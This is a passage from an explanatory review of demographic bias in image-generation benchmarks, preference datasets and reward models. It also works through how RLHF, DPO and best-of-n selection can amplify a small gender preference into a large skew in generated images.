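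Fairness tests can give very different results from quality tests. *INFELM* (2025) found that most image generators failed the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law that no group's rate should be less than 80% of the highest group's. This is a strict standard for generated images. With two genders, a generator fails if the more common one appears in more than about 56% of images, so failing doesn't necessarily mean the skew is extreme.

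### Who appears in the test images

Benchmark images can be as uneven as training images. In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) counted men and women in the validation data of six common datasets, using gender words in the captions or questions. VQAv2 had 20,000 questions about men and 9,498 about women. COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday scenes, had 725 images of men and 363 of women. But Conceptual Captions had slightly more women than men, as did NLVR2, a test in which a model judges whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images.

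A smaller group counts for less in the average, and its accuracy is harder to measure. If a group has only 50 items and a model scores 60% on them, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, which is small enough to detect a gap of 35 points but not one of five. To measure the difference between 95% and 90% accuracy with a margin of error of five points, a benchmark would need about 210 items from each group. NLVR2's validation data had only 91 sentences about men and 99 about women.

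Splitting the results by demographic group also requires labels that most benchmarks were not designed to include. Cabello and colleagues derived gender labels for COCO from its captions. These matched the labels from an earlier project, whose annotators looked at the people in the images, only 66.3% of the time. The comparison did not cover race, which captions mention less consistently.

### When the gap changes and the score does not

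Cabello and colleagues also tested directly whether group gaps and general performance change together. They pretrained three kinds of vision-language model from 2019 to 2022 (LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP) for one more pass over image-caption data. During this pass, they gradually replaced gendered words with neutral ones, so "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog". The share of neutral captions rose from 15% to 100%. They then trained the original and modified models on the same tasks and compared them.

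The table shows four of the comparisons. The overall scores are from the test data, and the gaps are from the validation data and given in percentage points. The third column gives the gap between the best and worst of three groups of items, which are about men, women, and people of unstated gender. The fourth column compares only the items about men and women.

| Model and task | Overall score | Largest gap | Gap between men and women |
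|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT (180,000 images), VQAv2 | 70.3 → 71.6 | 4.8 → 1.5 | 1.2 → 1.5 |
| LXMERT (3 million images), VQAv2 | 67.2 → 68.1 | 6.0 → 2.4 | 1.9 → 2.4 |
| BLIP, VQAv2 | 75.3 → 75.2 | 1.4 → 1.2 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| BLIP, NLVR2 | 79.7 → 79.3 | 6.0 → 10.9 | 4.6 → 10.9 |

In the first LXMERT model, the largest gap fell by more than two thirds while the overall score rose by 1.3 points. The researchers attribute most of that rise to the additional training rather than the neutral words. The gap narrowed mainly because accuracy on questions about people of unstated gender rose from 72.7% to 79.3%. The difference in accuracy between questions about men and questions about women grew slightly.

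In BLIP's NLVR2 results, the gap between men and women more than doubled, while the overall score changed by only 0.4 points. This is weak evidence that an average can hide a growing bias, because each group has so few sentences that the change amounts to about two more correct answers for men and four fewer for women. Most of the results also come from a single training run, and NLVR2 scores varied greatly between runs.

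The experiment shows that gaps between groups can grow or shrink while a benchmark score barely changes, so the score is a poor way to monitor them. It does not show that neutral captions reliably make models fairer, and the models tested were far smaller than current ones. A difference in accuracy also cannot by itself show that a model treats men and women differently, because the questions about men differ from the questions about women.

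### Broad evaluation suites

Some evaluation suites do measure bias and fairness. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga et al., 2023) introduced one called HEIM and used it to compare 26 image generators on 12 aspects. HEIM measures gender bias by generating images of people from prompts about occupations and personal descriptions, then using CLIP to label each person's gender. It measures fairness separately, as the drop in performance when a prompt is reworded to change a person's gender or to use African American dialect.

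For each aspect, HEIM reports a win rate, the chance that a model beats another model picked at random. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had a win rate of 97% for matching the prompt but only 10% for low gender bias, while the much weaker minDALL-E had 15% and 100%. These two are extreme cases. Across all 26 generators, the correlation between the two win rates is about -0.46, and it shrinks to about -0.15 without DALL-E 2, minDALL-E and one other weak model, CogView2. Win rates are also relative, so minDALL-E's 100% means that it was less biased than the other generators, not that it was unbiased.

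HEIM's results at least report bias in a separate column. *VHELM* ranks 22 image-reading models by their average win rate, and PAIRS is the only one of its 21 datasets assigned to bias. If all the datasets count equally, moving from last to first on PAIRS would raise a model's average win rate by at most 0.048. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o ranked first overall with a win rate of 0.793, ahead of the August version with 0.766, although the August version scored higher on PAIRS (95.4% against 87.3%). A win by one point also counts the same as a win by forty, so the ranking doesn't reflect how large a model's bias is.

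VHELM uses several more datasets to test fairness, including one of faces from different racial groups. The researchers compare accuracy between groups, but the overall ranking uses a model's average score on each dataset, which can hide gaps between them. The researchers found no large differences between the regions and dialects they compared, but cautioned that fairness "is not truly tested by existing benchmarks".

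Fairness has more weight in TrustGen, a suite that Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*. For vision-language models, it is one of six scores in the overall average. But the fairness score is an average of two tests. In one, the model must identify and oppose a stereotype in a story told partly in pictures. In the other, the model must choose between two options and gets credit for staying neutral.

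GPT-4o scored 21.6% on the stereotype test and 97.9% on the neutrality test, for a fairness score of 59.7. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 91.7% and 94.2% on the same tests. GPT-4o still had the higher overall average, 70.1 to Gemini's 68.4, because it did better on other aspects such as privacy and ethics. The stereotype test measures whether a model objects to someone else's stereotype, not whether the model itself treats people differently. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and one of the models tested.

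To test image generators, TrustGen turns a sentence such as "The mover is always a man" into a neutral prompt about movers. It lowers the score each time the stereotyped group appears as the main subject of an image. A generator that showed only women as movers would therefore get full marks on this item, even though its images would be just as one-sided.

The published results also contradict each other. DALL-E 3 has a fairness score of 66.1 in the summary of all results but 92.4 in the fairness section. With the lower figure, its overall score is 72.5, behind CogView-3-Plus at 75.0. With the fairness section's figures for every generator, DALL-E 3 would rank first. Fairness makes up a fifth of the overall score, which is enough to change the ranking, so which generator ranks first depends on which fairness figures are correct.

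In 2024, the VHELM researchers found that developers' own reports filled few of these gaps. They looked for tests of each aspect in benchmark papers, technical reports and launch announcements for the 22 models. They found no tests of bias, and tests of fairness for only two models, GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision. VHELM and HEIM both run on HELM, a Stanford framework that stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on June 1, 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, so those leaderboards will not show how later models perform on the same bias tests.

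## Do preference data and reward models favour some groups?

If annotators comparing images tend to choose pictures of one group, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to score pictures of that group higher. Many reward models also start from a pretrained encoder such as CLIP, so they can score groups differently even before they are trained on human choices.

### What people chose

Two public datasets from 2023 supply many of the human choices behind image reward models. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, HPDv2. Its 57 hired contractors ranked images made from the same prompt by how well the images matched the prompt and how attractive they were. The training data contains 107,515 groups of four images, each ranked by one person. Each ranking gives six pairwise comparisons, for a total of 645,090.

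For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where users typed their own prompts, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one. It collected 968,965 choices from 6,394 users.

Neither team set out to study race or gender. The "bias" that Wu and colleagues tried to remove from their data was a narrow range of image generators and an excess of style words such as "artstation".

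Cai, Qiu and colleagues later examined who appears in the images people chose in *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025). They used GPT-4o-mini to identify gender, ethnicity and activity in the captions, and three image-reading models to label the people in the images. They kept only examples with one of 42 verbs, such as "bake", "fish" or "read", which left 28,783 from HPDv2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic. For gender, they compared pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman.

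In HPDv2, annotators chose men more often for 18 of the 26 verbs with usable pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, users chose women more often for 11 of the 18 verbs with usable pairs. Cai and colleagues conclude that HPDv2 favours men and Pick-a-Pic favours women.

These counts are weak evidence of a preference. If annotators had no preference, each verb would be equally likely to lean towards men or women. A split at least as uneven as HPDv2's 18 to 8 would then occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Pick-a-Pic's 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. The HPDv2 result is therefore suggestive, while the Pick-a-Pic result is easily explained by chance. However, counting verbs ignores how many pairs each verb has and how lopsided the choices were, so a test on the individual pairs might detect a preference that this one misses.

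Even a clear preference for images of one gender would not prove that annotators cared about gender. The images in an HPDv2 pair come from different generators, or from a generator and a real photograph, and these differ in quality. In the test data, annotators agreed 91.5% of the time when they compared DALL-E 2 with the older generator GLIDE, but only 66% of the time when they compared it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the better generator also produces more images of men, those images will win more often for reasons unrelated to gender. Prompts can have the same effect, since an annotator who picks the image of a man for "a man fishing" is following the prompt.

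The ethnicity figures from Cai and colleagues are harder to interpret because they cover only the images annotators chose, not the ones they rejected. White people made up 43.34% of the people in the chosen images in HPDv2 and 40.08% in Pick-a-Pic, while equal shares for the seven ethnic groups would be about 14%. Cai and colleagues describe this as a strong preference for white people, but it shows a preference only if the share among rejected images was different. If white people were also 43% of the people in the rejected HPDv2 images, annotators had no preference, and if they were 50%, annotators chose them less often than other people. Image generators produce mostly white people when a prompt doesn't specify race, so a high share is likely whatever annotators prefer.

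### What the reward models score higher

Wu and colleagues made HPSv2.0 by training CLIP further on HPDv2. PickScore is a version of CLIP trained on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2.1 was trained on a newer dataset that its developers have not released. Cai and colleagues compared all three with CLIP, which shows what the extra training changed.

The researchers used the image generator FLUX to make 100 images for each combination of verb, ethnicity and gender. The prompts included the person's gender, as in "An East Asian woman is baking cookies". Each reward model then scored the images against a prompt that left gender out, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies". The researchers put the scores on a common scale, in standard deviations, and subtracted the average for women from the average for men. A positive result means images of men scored higher on average.

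| Model | Preference data | Men minus women | Change from CLIP | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | -0.07 | | |
| HPSv2.0 | HPDv2 | +0.60 | +0.68 | below 0.001 |
| HPSv2.1 | unreleased | -0.10 | -0.03 | 0.62 |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic | -0.12 | -0.04 | 0.41 |

HPSv2.0 clearly scores images of men higher than images of women. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of similar width, a randomly chosen image of a man would outscore one of a woman about two times in three. The gap appears in all seven ethnic groups, ranging from 0.48 for East Asian people to 0.73 for Black people.

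Cai and colleagues describe HPSv2.1 and PickScore as favouring women, but on average neither differs significantly from CLIP, which already slightly favoured women. Within some groups, PickScore's scores did show statistically significant shifts from CLIP's, by 0.20 towards men in images of Indian people and by 0.25 towards women in images of Latino people.

FLUX may draw men more convincingly than women, which would lead a model trained to recognise quality to score the images of men higher. This is unlikely to explain the whole result for HPSv2.0, because HPSv2.1 and PickScore also learned from human judgements of quality and scored the same images without a similar gap.

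For ethnicity, the researchers used prompts such as "A person is baking cookies" and converted each model's average scores for the seven groups into percentage shares. White people's share was 16.1% for CLIP, 10.1% for HPSv2.0, 12.4% for HPSv2.1 and 15.0% for PickScore. Their share was lower for HPSv2.0 than for CLIP, even though they were the largest group in HPSv2.0's training data. This is further reason not to read the 43% as a preference.

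Cai and colleagues also write that reward models amplify the biases in preference data. Their figures cannot establish this, because the result for the data is a count of verbs and the result for the models is a difference in standard deviations. A direct comparison would use the same man-woman pairs to measure how often people chose the man and how often the reward model scored him higher.

### Matched images with different scores

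Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested a wider range of prompts on images that other researchers had already matched. They used three datasets of counterfactual images, meaning sets of pictures that differ mainly in the perceived race or gender of the person:

- CausalFace contains faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose.
- SocialCounterfactuals shows people in occupational settings.
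- PAIRS, the source of the dentist question described earlier, shows people in various jobs and surroundings.

The researchers scored these images with HPS, PickScore and ImageReward, which all learned from human preferences, and with CLIP and VQAScore, which measure how well an image matches a text. The prompts named occupations, such as "a photo of a nurse", or described a person with a trait, such as "honest", "powerful" or "poor". For each prompt, a regression estimated how a model's score depends on race and gender:

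$$s=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{race}+\beta_2\,\text{gender}+\beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender})+\varepsilon$$

Here *s* is the score in standard deviations, β₁ measures differences between racial groups, and β₂ is the difference between women and men. The interaction term β₃ measures how much the gender gap differs between races. For example, a model might score white men higher than white women for "pilot", but not Asian men higher than Asian women. Everything else that affects the score is in ε. If a reward model responded only to quality and the prompt, and the images were perfectly matched, all three coefficients would be close to zero.

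Prompts that named an occupation produced the largest gender gaps, especially in CausalFace. On average across the reward models, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named an occupation, as did 23.4 of the 30 with the largest interactions. These counts are more striking if only a small share of all the prompts named an occupation. The effect was weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and backgrounds also show what a person does. The person's face seems to influence the score more when the image contains little other evidence of an occupation.

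The reward models also tended to score men higher for jobs that Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show are done mostly by men in the US, and women higher for jobs done mostly by women. However, the models still scored men higher for a substantial number of jobs in which women are the majority, while the reverse did not happen for jobs in which men are the majority.

These differences can still be harmful when they match labour statistics, because the score is supposed to measure how good a particular picture of a pilot is, not how many women work as pilots.

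Abdel Magid and colleagues also ranked the racial groups within each matched set and averaged the ranks. With both HPS and ImageReward, white people had the highest average rank and Asian people the lowest. This was true even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest", which suggests that the models score white faces higher in general rather than associating white people with good qualities.

VQAScore, by contrast, showed a stereotyped association in all three datasets. It ranked pictures of white people above pictures of Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. Someone who used VQAScore to keep only the best matches for a description would keep too many pictures of Black people for "a dishonest person" and too few for "an honest person".

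Average ranks, like the win rates in HEIM and VHELM, do not show how large the differences are. The matching is also imperfect because images in a set can differ in earrings, facial hair or background. Generated faces may also differ in attractiveness. Alvero and colleagues found that white faces made by image generators scored higher for attractiveness, and a model trained on human preferences might reward attractiveness itself.

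The result for HPS conflicts with that of Cai and colleagues, in which white people scored below average. A difference between versions of HPS cannot explain this, because both versions that Cai and colleagues tested gave white people less than an equal share. More likely, the results differ because one team scored scenes of everyday activities and the other scored portraits and workplace images against traits and occupations. The racial ordering therefore seems to depend on the images and prompts, and neither study can establish a general ranking.

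Text allows a stricter test, because exactly the same response can be scored under two prompts. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies this test to Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent reward model for language models, by changing only the race or gender named in the prompt. The model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt named a white or male person.

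Such a bonus may have little direct effect on training, because training usually compares responses to the same prompt and the bonus cancels out. The researchers consider it more important that the reward model gave higher scores to responses tailored to the person in the prompt. Training on such scores can teach a language model to answer people from different groups differently.

### Annotators, images or encoder?

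Demographic gaps in a reward model's scores could come from the annotators' tastes, the images they had to choose between, or the pretrained encoder. Existing studies only partly separate these causes.

The annotators of HPDv2 were 32 women and 25 men, so a male majority cannot explain why HPSv2.0 scores men higher. Wu and colleagues also report the annotators' age, education and employment, but not race or nationality. Less is known about the users of Pick-a-Pic, who found the app through sites such as Reddit and Discord. Wu and colleagues point out that possible bias is hard to analyse when online users are anonymous.

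Newer datasets select annotators more strictly. According to *HPSv3* (2025), annotators for a later dataset in the same series first had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and only pairs with a confidence level above 95% were used for training. These checks remove careless and idiosyncratic choices, but not preferences that nearly all annotators share. The confidence threshold also excludes pairs on which groups of annotators disagree, so a minority's taste may disappear from the data.

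More direct evidence about annotator groups comes from reward models for text. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) audited such models across nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity. They found significant gaps between groups, both in how well the models agreed with each group of users and in how the models scored responses associated with each group. Li and colleagues attribute these gaps to training data that can reflect social biases and to uneven participation in labelling.

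Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured how closely seven text reward models from 2023 matched the answers of 60 demographic groups to US opinion surveys. For each question, Elle converted the rewards for the possible answers into percentages and compared them with each group's answers. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

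The models also ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.30 for ethnic groups, which the models did not rank consistently. Their results on stereotype tests varied even more. Some models rewarded stereotyped statements more often than the opposite, while others showed little difference.

A reward model's high agreement with a group does not prove that the group's members labelled the data, because a model that gives nearly equal scores to every answer will seem to agree with any group whose members are evenly divided. Nor does agreement with a group mean that the model gives higher scores to pictures of that group. A model could match women's taste in images perfectly and still score pictures of men higher, if women tended to choose those pictures. The text audits show that reward models can represent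 some people's preferences better than others', but they don't show whose taste produced the scores of image reward models.

The encoder is a better-supported source for some of the gaps. CLIP was not trained on preference pairs, yet Abdel Magid and colleagues found that its scores also varied with race and gender, and that it generally ranked Black people last. PickScore inherits CLIP's associations, and its training was short, which left little opportunity to change them. Kirstain and colleagues trained it on 512,000 examples (4,000 steps of 128), less than one pass through their training data, in under an hour on eight graphics processors. This is consistent with PickScore's average gender gap being so close to CLIP's.

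Text reward models also keep traits of the models they start from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, training them on identical preference data. They then used the reward models to score every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while models built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love".

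With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. It took about 100,000 pairs to close the gap, and even then a third starting model, Qwen, still differed from the other two. These results concern values rather than race or gender, but they show that preference training does not reliably erase what a model learned earlier.

The encoder cannot be the main cause of HPSv2.0's gap between men and women, because CLIP had a slight gap in the opposite direction. HPSv2.0's gap must come mostly from the preference data or from how Wu and colleagues trained on them. In the data, the effects of annotators' taste are still hard to separate from those of differences between generators.

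Cai and colleagues showed that preference labels alone can make a reward model favour either men or women. From their FLUX images, they built 2.94 million pairs, each showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. They trained one reward model on labels that always preferred the man and another on labels that always preferred the woman. They also trained both models on 537,660 HPDv2 pairs without faces. The first model scored men 1.53 standard deviations higher than women, and the second scored women 0.74 higher than men.

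Although the two models were trained on exactly opposite labels, the first moved 1.60 towards men compared with CLIP, while the second moved only 0.67 towards women. The encoder, the images or the additional pairs must therefore also have affected the scores. The researchers assigned the labels by rule, so the experiment cannot measure what people prefer. If human annotators judged the same pairs, the labels would no longer depend on which generator drew more men.

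## How can a slight preference become a large skew?

Preference alignment makes high-scoring outputs more probable, but it does not train a model to show each group as often as annotators chose it. A small difference in score between two groups can therefore greatly change how often each one appears. The size of the change depends mainly on how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

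### The objective and its solution

With *r*(*x*, *y*) as the reward model's score for output *y* to prompt *x*, standard RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is the average reward. The sum in the second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model π<sub>ref</sub>. It is zero when the model's output probabilities match the reference model's, and it grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model near the kinds of outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the outputs.

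To find the best possible model, set the derivative with respect to each output's probability to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to one. As in the short derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), the result is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z*(*x*) only makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal aligned model thus multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

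Now suppose that a generator receives the prompt "a doctor", and that every image of a man scores *d* points higher than every image of a woman. *Z*(*x*) cancels when we compare the two groups, which leaves

$$\frac{P^*(\text{man})}{P^*(\text{woman})}=\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{man})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{woman})}\times e^{d/\beta}$$

### From 55% to 95%

Suppose annotators choose the man in 55% of comparisons between a man and a woman. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is *d* = ln(55/45) = 0.20. Suppose also that the reference model shows men in 70% of its images, or odds of 2.33 to 1.

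With β = 1, alignment multiplies these odds by 1.22, and the share of men rises to 74%. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 7.44, and the share rises to 94.6%. Developers use values this low. For example, Chen and Li (2026) set β to 0.1 when they trained image-reading models with DPO in *Language Bias in LVLMs*.

The table gives the share of men after alignment for three kinds of annotators:

| β | Choose the man 55% of the time | No preference | Choose the woman 55% of the time |
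|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| 0.5 | 77.7% | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| 0.2 | 86.4% | 70.0% | 46.1% |
| 0.1 | 94.6% | 70.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.05 | 99.2% | 70.0% | 4.0% |

A gender-neutral reward leaves the share at 70%, whatever the value of β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weak penalty tends to concentrate the ideal model on a single kind of output. It also shows that two outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, so alignment can preserve a skew without adding to it. Cai and colleagues write that a neutral reward would "merely reinforce" a generator's existing imbalance, but under this formula it would only leave the imbalance in place. They did not train a neutral reward model, so their experiments do not test the claim.

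When the reward favours women, lowering β first shrinks the skew and then reverses it. In this example, the two groups reach equal shares at a β of about 0.24, and any lower value produces a majority of women.

The KL penalty has little effect here because a model that already shows mostly men needs to change only slightly to show almost only men. Going from 70% to 94.6% men, with everything else unchanged, gives a KL divergence of 0.19, and even showing only men would give just 0.36. With β = 0.1, the penalty for the shift to 94.6% is 0.019 points, while the average reward rises by 0.049. With β = 1, the penalty would be 0.19 points, nearly four times the gain in reward.

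The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The gap of 0.60 standard deviations in HPSv2.0 therefore can't be used directly in the formula.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues studied this mechanism in language models (*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, 2024). In their example, 51% of people prefer one answer to a question and 49% prefer another. A model that only maximised reward would always give the majority's answer, because it scores slightly higher. They propose that the model should instead give the answers 51% and 49% of the time, which they call preference matching.

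They prove that standard RLHF generally does not reproduce the annotators' preferences. With β = 1, the aligned model's odds are the annotators' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. In the doctor example, matching the annotators would give 55% men, but RLHF gives 74%. RLHF matches the annotators only if the reference model gives both options equal odds.

Lower values of β also exaggerate the annotators' preference. With β = 0.1 and an evenly split reference model, an answer that more than 70% of people prefer gets a probability above 99%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model almost never gives the answer the minority prefers. It also occurs when the reference model gives one answer a probability close to zero, because an ordinary difference in reward can't make up for that. All these results assume a reward model that represents human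 preferences perfectly, so better preference data alone would not prevent the problem.

The proof describes the target of training, not what happened in any particular model. In experiments with two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model often gave one of two responses nearly all the probability. But a longer text almost always has a lower probability than a shorter one, so a large difference may come from length rather than a preference. The finding is also weak evidence about groups of people in images, because each group covers many possible outputs.

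To fix this, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy term, which rewards variety and does not involve the reference model. In theory this gives exact preference matching, but OPT-1.3B began to produce unnatural text, probably because most strings of words are meaningless and the KL penalty no longer discouraged them. They therefore applied the entropy term only to responses with a high enough probability under the reference model, and kept a KL-type penalty for the rest.

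This version reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's, measured as a KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT-1.3B. Llama's average response also more than doubled in length.

Preference matching would not necessarily balance the people in generated images. Suppose a generator can make 100 images of a doctor, all equally likely, and 70 of them show men. If all 100 have the same reward, preference matching gives them the same probability, and 70% of the output still shows men. The target itself is also open to question, because if images of men win 55% of comparisons, people do not necessarily want 55% of doctors in images to be men.

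### DPO, best-of-n and direct optimisation

In theory, DPO reaches the same solution as RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that solution to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels. DPO can then fit the aligned model directly to the preference pairs. Let ρ(*y*) be the model's probability for output *y* divided by the reference model's. For a preferred output *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected output *y*<sub>l</sub>, DPO minimises the loss

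$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\rho(y_l)}{\rho(y_w)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

If men win 55% of a large number of comparisons, the loss is lowest when the odds have grown by a factor of *e*<sup>0.20/β</sup>, as before. Nguyen and colleagues give the same kind of loss for image-reading models, adding the input image to the prompt.

The equivalence fails when one response in a pair wins every comparison. No finite reward gap fits such data, so DPO can keep lowering its loss by raising the odds of the winning response over the losing one, and the KL penalty no longer restrains it. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes this as overfitting. It is a practical risk because a pair judged only once always has a unanimous result.

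*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that an alternative, identity preference optimisation, uses the probability of winning as the reward. A 55% preference then becomes a gap of 0.05, and a unanimous one becomes a gap of 0.5 rather than infinity.

Best-of-*n* selection leaves the model unchanged. It generates *n* outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, so the choice depends only on how the rewards rank. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally likely outputs. The lower-scoring one is kept only if all *n* draws produce it, which has a probability of 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> however small the difference in reward.

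In the doctor example, if every man outscored every woman by even the slightest margin, the highest-scoring of four images would show a woman just 0.8% of the time. Real scores overlap, so the effect is smaller. If men outscored women in 55% of mixed pairs, choosing the higher-scoring of two images would raise the share of men only from 70% to 72.1%.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence after best-of-*n* selection is at most ln(*n*) − (*n* − 1)/*n*, a formula that earlier work had treated as the exact divergence. For *n* = 4 this limit is 0.64, well above the 0.36 needed to remove women from the doctor images. A small KL divergence is therefore no evidence that the demographic mix has stayed the same.

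A developer can also adjust a generator's weights directly in the direction that raises the reward. Cai and colleagues did this with the frames of generated videos, while also training the model to imitate a teacher model. If training used the reward alone, the ideal solution would put all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs, and the skew would depend on when training stopped. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the logarithm of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities changes linearly with training time under idealised conditions. Longer training then has much the same effect as a lower β.

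### Indirect routes

A reward model can favour a group without responding to gender or race. Suppose it gives 0.4 points more to doctors in white coats, and the reference model puts a coat on 60% of male doctors but only 30% of female ones. Alignment would raise the share of men among doctors from 70% to 72.5% with β = 1, and to 81.9% with β = 0.1. An audit that compared men and women in identical clothes would find no gender gap in this reward model's scores.

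This indirect effect can raise the share of men to at most 82.4%, which is their share among the reference model's doctors in white coats. As β falls, nearly all the images come to show white coats, so the overall share approaches that figure. A direct preference for men can raise it further.

Attractiveness could play the same role as the coat, because Alvero and colleagues found that generated white faces scored higher on it. Familiarity could also play this role. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour text that the base model already finds likely, even among equally correct responses. If so, even a perfectly estimated reward would favour conventional outputs.

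If people also prefer images of the more common group for this reason, the reward contains a term proportional to the logarithm of the group's share. When that term's weight equals β, alignment squares the odds, and a 70% share of men becomes 84%. But the evidence comes from text, and the same paper found that language models can also become too diverse.

Preference training can also change behaviour that nobody labelled. Chen and Li used preference pairs meant to reduce false descriptions of images. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of the preferred responses more when the model did not see the image than when it did. A model that relies more on text could also rely more on stereotypes in text, but Chen and Li did not test for demographic bias.

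### Where the formula fails

The odds formula assumes that the reward gap is constant, but scores vary within each group. If they follow bell curves with standard deviations σ<sub>m</sub> for men and σ<sub>w</sub> for women, the odds grow by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{d}{\beta}+\frac{\sigma_m^2-\sigma_w^2}{2\beta^2}\right)$$

where *d* is now the gap between the averages. Suppose the averages are equal, but the standard deviation is 0.3 for men and 0.2 for women. With β = 1 the share of men barely moves, from 70% to 70.5%. With β = 0.1 it reaches 96.6%, because a weak penalty gives most of the probability to the very best images, and more of those show men. An audit that compared only average scores would miss this.

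The gap also varies between prompts. A reward model that gives higher scores to men as pilots and women as nurses could make both sets of images more skewed without changing the overall share of men.

Real training rarely reaches the ideal solution. Stopping early usually leaves the model between the reference model and that solution, which limits the skew, though Xiao and colleagues point out that the solution itself remains biased. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot represent the ideal solution, a low β pushes it towards a few high-reward outputs, so it can end up less varied than the theory predicts. The argument concerns outputs that are either valid or invalid, and the paper presents it as a qualitative prediction.

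By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents complete collapse, because the ideal solution gives some probability to every output the reference model can produce. But that probability can be tiny. In the doctor example, with β = 0.01, a woman would appear in fewer than one image in a billion.

A low β also magnifies any errors in the reward model. If the model estimated the gap as 0.40 instead of 0.20, the share of men at β = 0.1 would be 99.2% rather than 94.6%. If annotators had no preference but the model learned a gap of 0.05 by chance, the share would still rise from 70% to 79% at the same β. Xiao and colleagues note that reward models often overfit their training comparisons, and suggest that β can partly correct for a badly scaled reward.

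## Does preference alignment amplify bias in image and video generators?

Experiments show that preference alignment can increase or reduce demographic bias in image and video generators, depending largely on the reward model. In the most direct test, one reward model increased a video generator's male majority, and two others greatly reduced it. In image generators, optimising for some reward models turned most non-white people white, although the size of that effect was measured with an imperfect classifier.

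### One video model, three reward models

Cai and colleagues started from VCM-VC2, a fast version of the video generator VideoCrafter2, and trained it separately with three reward models: HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. In each run, they trained the generator for 200 steps to raise the reward model's score for its video frames, while it continued to learn from ordinary videos. The starting model and procedure were the same, so differences between the three results must come from the reward models or from chance.

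The test prompts described a person doing one of 42 activities, such as baking cookies in a kitchen. Each prompt named one of seven ethnic groups but no gender. With ten videos for each of the 294 prompts, every model produced 2,940 videos. For each activity and ethnic group, the researchers calculated a gender score:

$$g=\frac{N_{\text{men}}-N_{\text{women}}}{N_{\text{men}}+N_{\text{women}}}$$

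A score of 1 means that every video showed a man, 0 means an even split, and −1 means that every video showed a woman. At 0.5, there are three men for every woman.

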